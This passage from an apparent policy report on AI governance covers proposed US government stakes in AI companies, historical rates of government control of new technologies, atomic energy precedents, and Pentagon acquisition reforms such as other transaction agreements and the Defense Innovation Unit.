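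Nexperia's own sales grew again in the third quarter, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* (2026). The court-appointed officials are now asking whether investors would buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, but the officials deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

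### Proposals for the AI companies

On June 5, 2026, a week before the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Trump confirmed reports that his administration was considering taking stakes in AI companies. He described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public," which would become a partner in the companies. The government might use the returns to pay households a dividend (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Five days later, Trump said that he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss giving something back, and that the public would become "very rich."

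The idea apparently came from OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026), Sam Altman had been discussing it with the administration for more than a year. In April OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and pay out the returns, much as Alaska shares its oil money with residents. In July the Financial Times reported a figure of 5 percent. Moon (2026) reports that Altman wanted every leading AI company to contribute a stake of that size.

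Five percent of OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). If the government sold the whole stake at that price and divided the money among the roughly 130 million American households, each would get a one-time payment of about $330. Stakes in several companies would bring in more, but the public would not become very rich unless the stakes rose enormously in value.

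Anthropic does not seem to have made a similar offer. A source told Reuters in early July that the company and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). This doesn't necessarily conflict with earlier reports of talks with several AI companies, since those reports did not name all of the companies.

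Sanders wants far more than that. In a June 1 article in *The New York Times*, he announced a bill to make the leading AI companies hand over 50 percent of their shares, and said the money should support health care, education and housing. Investors then valued OpenAI at about $850 billion and Anthropic at more than $900 billion, so half of those two companies alone would have been worth at least $875 billion. Trump said that on the economics he and Sanders "aren't that far apart." But a compulsory transfer of half the shares could give the government control, while the voluntary gift of 5 percent that OpenAI suggested would leave its owners in charge. Sanders's plan would also have to survive a claim for compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

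No agreement appears to have followed. AI developers were not among the industries in Lincicome's August list.

### Ackerman and Thierer on nationalization

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, thinks even Sanders's plan is too generous to the owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to take over the AI companies and pay the owners nothing. He argues that a few executives control a technology that their own researchers say might kill everyone, and that could destroy many office jobs. The public can't see inside the laboratories to judge whether these warnings are honest or a way to inflate share prices. Ackerman sees this as a question of sovereignty, and thinks a society should not leave that much power with people it did not elect and can't trust.

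Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes every form of government ownership, including small stakes. He argues that officials who own AI companies will choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support, so companies will compete for political favor. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and he doubts that a state-run industry would have left room for them. His other main worry is that a government with influence over AI companies could press them to change what their models tell people. He would use broad taxes and general regulations to share the wealth or reduce the risks.

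Ackerman expects the Defense Production Act to provide the power to nationalize AI companies, but the Act no longer allows requisition, and the owners would be entitled to compensation. He also warns that these companies are becoming part of the national security state, but nationalizing them would give that state direct control of their models. His answer to this depends on a revived American left winning power and keeping it, because the next administration would inherit the models.

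Thierer's case is strongest against full nationalization. Much of his historical evidence concerns regulation, including the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares and came to protect the airlines from competition. The board's record shows that officials can favor established companies without owning shares in them. That also weakens the case for his own alternative, if regulators write the rules for a few large AI companies. He treats a small stake and outright ownership as versions of the same mistake, although the Intel terms give the government much less formal power than the U.S. Steel veto.

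On the narrower goal of sharing AI's profits, Thierer has the better argument. A tax can raise money from every AI company without making the government a part owner. Shares have the advantage of gaining value before a company makes taxable profits. But they can also lose value, as Intel's did after June, and somebody has to decide who controls the money. If the proceeds go to the Treasury, Congress must appropriate them, whereas a separate fund would need its own managers and rules.

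### When the regulator and customer is also an owner

A government that regulates a company, buys from it and owns part of it has reasons to treat it differently from its rivals. Suppose the United States held 5 percent of OpenAI at the March valuation. A safety review that cut the company's value by a tenth would take about $4.3 billion off the government's stake, so reviewers would know that delaying a new model might hurt the public's investment. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, OpenAI took on some of the work. If the government had owned part of OpenAI but not Anthropic, it would have had a financial interest in that decision, and Anthropic would have had another argument in court.

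Intel's passive voting terms don't solve this, because officials can affect a company's fortunes through contracts, tariffs and export rules without casting a vote. Shapiro told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Intel's competitors could reasonably resent his offering government favor as a reason to accept the deal. Intel, which made 76 percent of its 2024 sales outside the United States, also warned shareholders that foreign governments might impose new restrictions on a company partly owned by the U.S. government.

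Officials' own investments are another problem. Fortune reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, after the government's stake had helped lift the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his assets are in a trust managed by his children. Intel is public, so outsiders can follow its share price, but some of the government's other stakes are in private companies that file no public securities reports, which makes favoritism harder to detect.

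An independent fund with no vote and no contact with regulators would reduce these conflicts, although officials would still know what it owned. Altman's idea of taking 5 percent of every leading company would also give officials less reason to favor OpenAI over Anthropic. But the government would then profit from the established companies as a group, and might be slower to approve a new competitor or to stop all of them from releasing something dangerous.

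## How often governments take over new technology

Takeovers produce court rulings, hearings and histories, while technologies that officials left alone leave much less of a record. A list of well-known cases therefore makes takeovers look normal. Seven takeovers would suggest a strong pattern if only ten important technologies had appeared in the same period, but a weak one if 200 had. To estimate the rate, a researcher has to first choose the technologies by a criterion unrelated to what the government did, then count how many were taken over.

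The researcher also has to decide what counts as control. Governments regulate nearly every industry, so a loose definition would include almost everything.

### Counting inventions

*Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, tries to count how often governments take over new technology. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The cases come from an unpublished list by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways, which covers 1880 to 2023 and includes technologies that resemble AGI in some way. Some are general-purpose technologies, which start with a lot of room for improvement and end up with many uses across the economy.

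The study counts a technology as government-controlled if, just before the first success, the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. A joint project with a company can qualify, but ordinary regulation doesn't. The laser (1960) counts as 0 (not controlled) and the first synthetic virus (2002) as 1 (controlled). The electronic computer counts as 0.33 because several groups developed it under different arrangements.

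The list adds up to 27.5 cases, of which the US government controlled 7.71, a base rate of 28 percent. Government employees completed 6.04 of the controlled cases and contractors the other 1.67.

The study then adjusts the rate for two features of AI. The government controlled 35 percent of the technologies from the world wars and the Cold War, but only 19 percent of the others. If the United States and China spend the next ten years in a cold war, and 30 percent of the years after that are also cold-war years, the rate for the later period is 0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 35, or 23.8 percent. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 56 percent chance that AGI would arrive within ten years, so the combined rate is 0.56 × 35 + 0.44 × 23.8, or about 30 percent. In a more peaceful future, it is 20 percent.

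The other adjustment is for cost. The government controlled 3 of the 8 technologies that cost the equivalent of a billion dollars or more today, and 4.7 of the 19.5 cheaper ones. Because AI is also expensive, we can count each expensive case three times, which gives a rate of 13.7 ÷ 43.5, or 31 percent. The threefold weight is a guess, but ignoring the cheaper cases completely would only raise the rate to 38 percent.

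Several of the study's codings are debatable. A university team made the synthetic virus with Pentagon research money, but funding research gives less control than deciding what to do with the result. The airplane is coded as private because the Wrights were private inventors, though the government had a good deal of power over the industry by 1917. Karl Benz built his automobile in Germany, where the US government could not have controlled it. The study also acknowledges that its list leaves out the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35 fighter. The table shows how the base rate changes if each of these judgments is reversed.

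| Change | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.71 ÷ 27.5 | 28% |
| Synthetic virus not under government control | 6.71 ÷ 27.5 | 24% |
| Automobile removed | 7.71 ÷ 26.5 | 29% |
| CRISPR added as private, F-35 as government | 8.71 ÷ 29.5 | 30% |
| Computer fully under government control | 8.38 ÷ 27.5 | 30% |
| Airplane under government control | 8.71 ÷ 27.5 | 32% |
| Computer and airplane both under government control | 9.38 ÷ 27.5 | 34% |

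Reclassifying one whole case changes the overall rate by less than four percentage points, but the comparisons within the data are fragile. If one of the three expensive government projects were really private, the rate for expensive technologies would fall to 25 percent, about the same as for cheap ones. Two more government cases in peacetime would erase the difference between war and peace. Even if every case is coded correctly, a random sample this small would be consistent with a true rate from about 15 to 47 percent.

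A commenter on the study called the data "sketchy" and complained that the list mixes whole fields, such as nanotechnology, with single experiments. The commenter added that AI itself would count as private by this method, because academics invented neural networks with little government involvement. (Even that label is debatable, since the Navy helped pay for one of the earliest neural networks, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron.) The author replied that the labels were imperfect but reasonable on average.

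A more basic problem is that the study records who controlled a technology when it first worked, not whether the government commandeered it later. The takeover rate depends on what happened to the 19.8 cases that began outside US government control, which the study doesn't follow any further. If officials later compelled the owners in two of those cases, the rate would be about 10 percent; if they did so in five, it would be about 25 percent. Finding the actual rate would require checking the later history of each case.

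*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the report of a forecasting workshop, uses 35 innovations, all of them American. It also has a stricter test, under which the government must decide when development starts and stops and must acquire the result. Even so, the government-led share comes out higher in most categories:

| Comparison group | Led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Past AI systems | 23% |
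| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Ambitious goals in science and engineering | 63% |
| Projects costing more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |

Frontier AI arguably belongs in all five groups, so a forecaster can justify almost any starting estimate. I expect the last group to be the most misleading.

Private investors can now pay for projects of that size. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026. That is about 0.1 percent of GDP.

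### A life cycle of strategic technologies

A count doesn't explain why governments step in when they do. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, offers an explanation for technologies that have many economic uses and also affect national security. The state wants growth, military strength and protection from danger, companies want profit, and researchers want to do research. These goals stay much the same as the technology matures, but money, expertise and legal power change hands. Leung divides the process into three phases:

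1. **Emergence and promise.** The government pays for most of the research, because private investors find it too uncertain. Universities and government laboratories do the work.
2. **Commercialization and proliferation.** Companies take over most of the funding and expertise. The armed forces notice military uses, often after a success in combat, and officials begin to worry about who else might get the technology.
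3. **Consolidation and contestation.** A few large companies dominate. A sudden event, such as an accident or a case of misuse, typically sets off a burst of regulation. The state now depends on the companies and also tries harder to stop them from spreading what they make.

Leung tests the model on three American cases. The table gives her verdict on how relations should change as a technology matures.

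| Prediction | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state depends more on companies' technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state does more to stop companies spreading it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies face more backlash for selling to the state | No | No | Yes |
| The state matters less as a supporter of research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state does more to stop researchers spreading knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
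| Companies support more of the research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers clash more with companies over ethics | No | Yes | No |

Aerospace fits the pattern least well. It began as a defense technology, and its companies still depend largely on government contracts, so neither they nor their researchers had much reason to oppose the government. Leung's case study starts with the space race in 1957, so it leaves out the Wright brothers' self-funded airplane. The government tightened control mainly through export rules on satellites, as officials came to see China as a threat in space.

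Biotechnology began in civilian laboratories. Private investment grew rapidly after 1980, when the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*. Security became a major concern only after the anthrax letters of 2001, when Congress restricted foreign researchers' access to sensitive work. Cryptography follows the model most closely, although companies won the fight over export controls.

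Sixteen of the 21 predictions came true, but this is not an independent test, because Leung refined the model while studying the same cases. She also chose technologies that mattered to national security, so her work can't show how often a new technology becomes important to national security. She found mostly restriction. The government did not seize an industry in any of the three cases, and its attempt to control cryptography largely failed.

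Her predictions about AI are a better test, because she made them in 2019. She expected governments to put more restrictions on AI companies, particularly through export controls, when many people thought the companies were too powerful to regulate. She also expected some companies to resist military work and others to sell to the state with little conflict. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models fits the first prediction very well. The second prediction fits less well, because Anthropic was an early military supplier and objected to two uses, not to military work in general.

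### Atomic energy

The US government was involved in nuclear technology almost from the beginning, so the atomic bomb is a weak precedent for a takeover of privately developed AI, though people who expect one usually make that comparison. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938. By October 1939 President Roosevelt had set up a committee on uranium, which soon approved about $6,000 for experiments. The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that followed, had cost nearly $2 billion by 1946, or about 0.3 percent of the country's economic output in those years. Companies such as DuPont ran some of the plants, but the government owned them.

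The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this wartime position into a legal monopoly. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the facilities that could produce it. Anyone who held such material had to give it up for just compensation. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a license to transfer the ore.

The Act's patent rules went further than anything the government did to the Wrights' patent. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and Congress revoked existing patents on such inventions, again with compensation. Inventors could still patent other uses of atomic energy, but the commission could declare one of those patents "affected with the public interest" and license it to others for a reasonable royalty.

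The secrecy rules covered "restricted data," which included nearly everything about weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material for power. The rules applied to information as soon as someone produced it, even if that person had never worked for the government. Sharing it with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty. The Act also barred exchanging information about industrial uses with other countries, even Britain and Canada, America's wartime partners.

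The monopoly on knowledge did not last, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Vermeer thinks an attempt at sole ownership of frontier AI might prove just as unrealistic. American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them own and operate reactors under license, see some of the restricted data they needed, and patent civilian inventions more freely. The government kept its ownership of the fuel until 1964, and patents on nuclear weapons remained illegal.

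Control of atomic energy moved from the state to private companies, the opposite of a late takeover. In 1946, Congress had no established industry to seize, no large group of customers to cut off and few shareholders to compensate. Frontier AI was already an established industry with many customers and shareholders when the government began to pressure its developers.

The secrecy rules are a better precedent because they can cover an outsider's own ideas. In 1979 the government used them to get a judge to block *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced the information together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A secrecy law for AI research would face the same difficulty, and many more people would already know the secrets.

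### Two forecasts from 2024

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, basing his forecast on the Manhattan Project. He thought officials would conclude that AI would be decisive in war and that start-ups could not keep it safe from Chinese spies. The leading companies would then join a national effort. He suggested that they might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and did not insist on formal nationalization.

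Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, replied later that year that a single government project was unlikely. The largest developers belonged to companies worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI work was hard to separate from the rest of the business. American politicians also tended to believe that competition had produced the country's lead. The group expected soft nationalization instead, in which the government would add controls one at a time as its security worries grew and take ownership only as a last resort. It listed 13 categories of possible measures. The table compares some of them with events up to early December 2026.

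| Measure on the 2024 list | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early government access to models | Anthropic promised it, and other companies can volunteer |
| Government approval of customers | Officials approved the first users of GPT-5.6 |
| Limits on foreign users | An export license requirement on two Anthropic models, lifted after 18 days |
| Government shareholding | Talks, but apparently no deal with an AI developer |
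| Approval before large training runs | No public requirement |
| Full acquisition of a developer | None |

Soft nationalization describes 2026 better. Officials influenced who could use certain models and when, but none of their measures let them decide what a company trained. But Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and a crisis could still produce the project he described.

The better forecast was also the easier one to get right. A reader of the 2024 proposal objected that some of the listed measures, such as ordinary contracts and some kinds of oversight, were too mild to count as soft nationalization. A forecast that almost any new rule would confirm is not very informative. The list also did not include the most dramatic move of the year, when the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, an American developer, from government work. It included only measures that would draw AI companies closer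 to the government or restrict what they did.

Six professional forecasters and five policy experts at the workshop considered who would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that it appears in the United States by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. That total included 14 points for a consortium of laboratories, 9 for a single contractor, 4 for a government laboratory, 4 for nationalizing a company partway through and 3 for legally compelling one. The average 90 percent range for the overall forecast ran from 11 to 61 percent, and the participants barely changed their views after hours of discussion.

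The figure for compulsion is low partly because the workshop counted a contract signed under pressure as voluntary unless the government used a legal instrument, such as an order under the Defense Production Act. If Anthropic had given in to Hegseth's threats in February, the workshop would not have counted that as compulsion. It would not have counted it as a government-led project either, because the Pentagon was demanding freedom to use Claude, not authority over its training.

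In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) agree that governments will become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and say they have seen no credible account of how a hands-off approach could last. But they think a national project would be unacceptably dangerous because it could start an arms race and the government might lose control of the AI it built. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, want countries to develop the ability to jointly halt frontier AI.

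### Was government control predictable?

Grogan argues that the Pentagon's action against Anthropic was a predictable assertion of control. He writes that governments have brought every technology with both civilian and military uses under their authority once it changed the balance of state power. His examples include nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography. He says these technologies came under government authority in different ways, and that AI companies were naive to expect an exemption.

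Grogan limits his claim to "national security applications," which makes it much less striking. Any government decides what its own army uses and who may handle its secrets. The United States runs classified computer networks, for example, but that did not give it control of the public internet. Cryptography fits his claim poorly, because the government demanded access to private encryption and mostly didn't get it. He also wrote in March 2026, after the ultimatum and the designation, so he was explaining events that had already happened. Leung's thesis is much better evidence that they could have been predicted.

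He also points out that a government with its own copy of an open model doesn't need the maker's continued cooperation, and that the maker can't withdraw the model or change its terms later. If open models are good enough for military work, officials have less reason to commandeer a closed one.

Vermeer is more cautious about historical comparisons. He chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, so his four cases can't show how often takeovers happen either. They are still a useful check on Grogan, because none of them is a successful late takeover. The state controlled nuclear technology from the start. It paid for much of the early internet, then finished handing the network to private operators in 1995. Genetic engineers paused some of their own experiments in the 1970s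 until they agreed on safety rules.

Vermeer warns against treating AI as one technology with one historical match. The nuclear model might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. That model also needs broad agreement about the danger. Images of Hiroshima helped create such agreement about nuclear weapons, but it has so far been missing for AI. The internet model suits AI that poses little risk. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to build, he thinks aggressive controls could fail as encryption policy did.

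He is particularly wary of policies that depend on controlling the spread of software or model weights, which nobody can recall once a developer has published them.

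## Faster ways for governments to buy commercial technology

If the Army had bought from the Wright brothers in 1905, when they were eager to sell, the government might not have needed to threaten condemnation of the aircraft patents in 1917. The Pentagon has spent a decade creating faster ways to buy commercial products and since 2025 has tried to make them the norm, so there is now some evidence of how well they work.

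### Routes around standard contracting

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook that sets much of a contract's wording and procedure. Other transaction agreements (OTAs) are exempt, so the two sides can negotiate every term. Congress gave the Pentagon's research agency the power to use OTAs in 1989, then extended it to the whole Defense Department and to prototypes and production.

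According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a prototype OTA must meet at least one of several conditions. The most common is that a "nontraditional" contractor, broadly a company that doesn't normally do defense work, plays a significant role. If the department held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the department can move the same company into production without a second competition.

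An OTA still needs some way of choosing the company. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon created in 2015 to work with technology start-ups, introduced one the following year, called the commercial solutions opening. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes the stages:

1. A military organization brings DIU a problem, and DIU checks that a commercial market exists for solutions.
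2. DIU publishes a short statement of the problem. Over about ten days, companies answer with a paper of about five pages or a deck of up to 15 slides.
3. DIU invites the best candidates to pitch, asks the most promising for full proposals and negotiates agreements. This is supposed to take 60 to 90 days.
4. The companies build and test prototypes for 12 to 24 months.
5. The military decides whether to buy the product in quantity.

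DIU starts from a problem, so nobody has to write a detailed requirement for a product the military has never seen. DIU's military partners supply more than 90 percent of the money for prototypes.

The software acquisition pathway, created in 2020, sets rules for managing a program under any type of contract. Teams release software in small steps and revise it with users instead of first working through a long list of requirements. In March 2025 Hegseth made it the preferred pathway for software and made commercial solutions openings and OTAs the default ways to choose suppliers and contract with them.

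In-Q-Tel usually gets involved earlier than any of these. The CIA helped set it up in 1999 as an independent nonprofit that invests in start-ups for the intelligence agencies. It typically buys a small stake and pays the company to adapt its product to an agency's needs. It backed Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth after Google bought the company in 2004. Its investments give the agencies early knowledge of a product and some influence over its features, but an agency still needs a contract and a budget to use the product widely.

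### From problem to production contract

In one DIU project, the Navy wanted to replace the small underwater drones it used to find and identify objects on the seabed. It wanted a vehicle that had encryption and could be reconfigured for different jobs. In total, $16.9 million was committed to the project, and two companies finished prototypes in 2019.

The Navy gave one of them a production contract in 2023. HII, the shipbuilder that by then owned the winning design, announced an initial order for nine vehicles and said the contract could grow to 200 vehicles and more than $347 million over five years. The Navy could still buy the other prototype.

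About four years passed between the completion of the prototypes and the production contract, longer than an ordinary purchase of finished software might take in total. DIU officials told GAO that a working prototype can still stall because the program office has trouble securing long-term funding. DIU can shorten the competition, but the money for production still has to come through the budget.

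A cybersecurity project shows how an early budget can help. In 2021 DIU made four agreements for commercial data on hackers' activity, and US Cyber Command was ready from the start to pay for both the prototypes and any follow-on work. The project cost $3.4 million. All four prototypes were finished by early 2023, and three had led to production awards by September 2024.

### Suing for a chance to compete

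Some companies entered the military market only after going to court. SpaceX had already received about $396 million from NASA toward its Falcon 9 rocket and Dragon capsule, under NASA's version of an OTA. But the military bought nearly all its large launches from United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. In December 2013 the Air Force committed to buying 36 rocket cores from the venture without competition, in a deal worth about $11 billion.

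SpaceX sued in the Court of Federal Claims on April 28, 2014, arguing that the Air Force should have let it bid for some of the launches ordered from United Launch Alliance. The Air Force had not yet certified the Falcon 9 for such missions. The two sides settled in January 2015, before the court ruled on the merits. The Air Force kept the order but agreed to open more launches to competition, and it certified the Falcon 9 that May. In April 2016 it awarded SpaceX an $82.7 million contract to launch a GPS satellite, for which United Launch Alliance had not bid.

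Palantir, a data-analysis company, had to sue the Army to get its product considered, even though In-Q-Tel was an early investor. The Army was developing its own system for combining battlefield intelligence, and in December 2015 it sought a single contractor to build the next version. Palantir sold a finished product that it said could do the job, but the Army was asking for development work.

A 1994 law requires agencies to find out, as far as practicable, whether commercial products could meet their needs. Palantir sued over an Army contract on June 30, 2016, after the GAO rejected its protest. In October, Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled that the Army had not properly determined whether commercial products could meet its needs, and she barred it from awarding the contract until it did. An appeals court upheld her decision in 2018. The Army was still free to choose another company, but it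 tested Palantir's product against one from Raytheon and chose Palantir in March 2019 for a program worth up to $876 million.

These companies used the law to compel the government to consider technology it had passed over. But this remedy is slow and expensive. SpaceX and Palantir had wealthy backers and other customers, while a start-up with one product and enough cash for a year would probably have given up.

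### The overhaul announced in November 2025

The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* sets out a broader reform that Hegseth announced in November 2025. Officials called portfolio acquisition executives would each manage a group of related programs, with power to move money between them and drop features that would delay delivery. Buyers would consider commercial products by default, describe problems to industry instead of writing detailed requirements, and accept equipment that meets most of their needs if it can arrive sooner. The department also promised bigger and longer contracts so that suppliers would invest in factories.

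Parts of this depended on Congress. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 exempts smaller programs from some regulation and creates a program within DIU to help promising technologies reach production, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary*. Lawmakers were more cautious about giving up control of spending. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms* reports that they doubted the Pentagon's case for more budget flexibility and wanted more investment in its acquisition staff.

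The administration is also rewriting the FAR for the whole federal government. It first published replacement text in 2025, which agencies adopted as standing exceptions to the existing rules, so they were already signing contracts on the new terms when formal rulemaking started, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. On June 23, 2026, the council that writes the FAR proposed the first four of 12 planned rules, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reports that four more followed on September 18, with 31 days for public comment. The rules would require a review of the FAR at least every four years, according to the White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026).

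The Pentagon has carried out some of its plan. In January 2026 Hegseth made DIU a permanent field activity of the department. A drone program that started the next month will spend $1.1 billion over 18 months, DIU's director, Owen West (2026), told Congress in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*. Companies compete in four rounds, and the troops who will use the drones designed the contest and judge the results. Edwards (2026) reports in *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* that in July the Army gave its portfolio executives the authority to decide when equipment is ready to issue to troops, a step called materiel release.

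The most important change, letting portfolio managers make trade-offs such as giving up a feature for an earlier delivery date, is less advanced. Without that authority, their job is much the same as before, despite the new title. On December 3, 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* compared the military services' reform plans with the practices of leading companies. The plans brought more people's views into portfolio managers' decisions but did not fully empower the managers to make trade-offs, which the GAO attributed partly to hesitancy within the services.

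Outside opinion of the reforms is mixed. The Reagan Institute, a policy center, raised the Pentagon's grade for "customer clarity" from D+ to B- in its report card, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Policy Reforms Boost Innovation Base, Report Finds* (2026). But the institute's policy director said the grade factored in stated intentions and expected funding, so it is weak evidence of results. In AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026), Mackenzie Eaglen warns that the reforms won't last without sustained support and structural change.

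### What the faster routes have delivered

The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through prototype and production OTAs in fiscal 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Most of the growth came before 2021, as the GAO figures below show (in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars).

| Fiscal year | Prototype OTAs | Production OTAs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 |
| 2022 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 11.8 |
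| 2023 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| 2024 | 16.1 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

The 2021 total includes $3.4 billion that the Army committed for the pandemic. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use*, a December 2025 market analysis, found no real increase in the use of these methods in the first months after Hegseth's March 2025 order.

It is hard to say how many OTA prototypes reach production, because the Pentagon tracks production OTAs but has no reliable record of the standard contracts that follow a prototype. Officials compiled a list of 48 such contracts by hand for fiscal 2023, but the GAO found that only seven belonged on it. Congress therefore can't tell what it got for the $56 billion that went into prototype OTAs over four years.

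DIU keeps better records, but its success rate depends on how one counts. From fiscal 2016 to 2023 it made 450 prototype agreements, of which 62, or about 14 percent, had led to production. DIU reports a rate of 51 percent because it counts projects rather than agreements, and includes only projects with at least one completed prototype. That is a reasonable way to judge DIU, since it often pays several companies to work on the same problem. The lower figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to take part, though it will rise as unfinished prototypes mature. In fiscal 2024 DIU made 81 new agreements and moved 13 products into production, which raised its reported rate to 56 percent, Doug Beck, then its director, told Congress.

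DIU also made awards more slowly than it intended, taking about 172 days on average and missing its 90-day goal 85 percent of the time. Six months is still quick for the Pentagon. In the GAO's review of 18 weapon projects that used OTAs, awards took from about one month to 16 months, and officials generally thought OTAs had saved time. But the Pentagon's guide calls it a myth that OTAs are always faster, since negotiating every term can take longer than accepting standard ones.

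GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the average time to deliver a capability in major weapons programs had risen to more than 12 years. Many of these programs began long before the current reforms, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the reforms will work. Only three programs in the review reported using the software pathway, more than a year after Hegseth had made it the preferred one. But the review covers the costliest weapons, so it would miss smaller software projects.

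Some delays have nothing to do with contracts. In 2019 the Army used an OTA to develop a longer-range howitzer, but the gun couldn't withstand repeated firing, and the Army canceled the project in 2023. Pentagon officials told the GAO that a well-written OTA can't make up for poor planning.

### Competition and oversight

Critics worry that OTAs let the government pick favorites. Companies compete at the prototype stage, when the eventual order may be small and uncertain, and the winner can then get a very large production deal without competing again. The Army gave Microsoft a production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years for augmented-reality headsets. The program had technical problems and delays, and by April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition.

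Newcomers also receive less OTA money than the purpose of these agreements suggests. About 94 percent of the money went to agreements in which a nontraditional contractor played a significant part, but that contractor may be a small supplier to a much larger firm. Traditional companies such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon led most of the 18 weapon projects. The Pentagon doesn't know how much of the money went to nontraditional companies, a legal category that includes Microsoft and the drugmaker AstraZeneca.

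Competition is stronger at DIU. One of its projects, a communications network linking government and commercial satellites, drew 132 proposals and led to nine agreements. Testing several working prototypes is arguably a better form of competition than scoring written promises. But an outsider can become the new incumbent. In August 2025, the Army signed an agreement with Palantir that allows up to $10 billion in purchases over ten years.

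Losing bidders have fewer ways to challenge an OTA. SpaceX sued again in 2019, after the Air Force used OTAs to fund its rivals' rockets. The Court of Federal Claims, which had heard SpaceX's first case, ruled that it had no jurisdiction and transferred the suit to a district court in California, where SpaceX lost. The November 2025 strategy also promises to "make protest losers pay," but the actual proposal would only let the government withhold profit from an incumbent that keeps its contract running by filing a baseless protest. That wouldn't have deterred Palantir in 2016, because it wasn't the incumbent.

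Weaker oversight of prices may be the more serious problem. Standard contracts often require companies to document their costs in a set way, but OTAs may not require this. One official who had handled a production OTA told the GAO that the government would have got a better deal under a standard contract. Ten of the 18 weapon projects had switched, or planned to switch, to standard contracts before production, partly for this reason. But a start-up may lack an accounting system that meets the Pentagon's rules, so the cost requirements can exclude the companies that OTAs are meant to attract.

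The FAR rewrite would also stop requiring agencies to announce significant contract awards, although they would still have to post them on a federal website, according to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). That seems a small loss of transparency compared with the missing data on OTAs.

An agreement without standard protections depends on the judgment of the official who writes it, and the Pentagon has been losing experienced staff. In the first half of 2025, it approved more than 48,000 employees, about 6 percent of its workforce, for a resignation program. Of 48 weapon programs that the GAO surveyed, 40 reported trouble keeping or hiring acquisition staff, and one had lost 38 percent of its core team in a year. Even before these losses, one part of the department had turned down requests for production OTAs because it lacked qualified staff. The weakest part of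 the reform is probably that it makes OTAs the default while the Pentagon is cutting the staff who negotiate them.

### Who decides how the product is used

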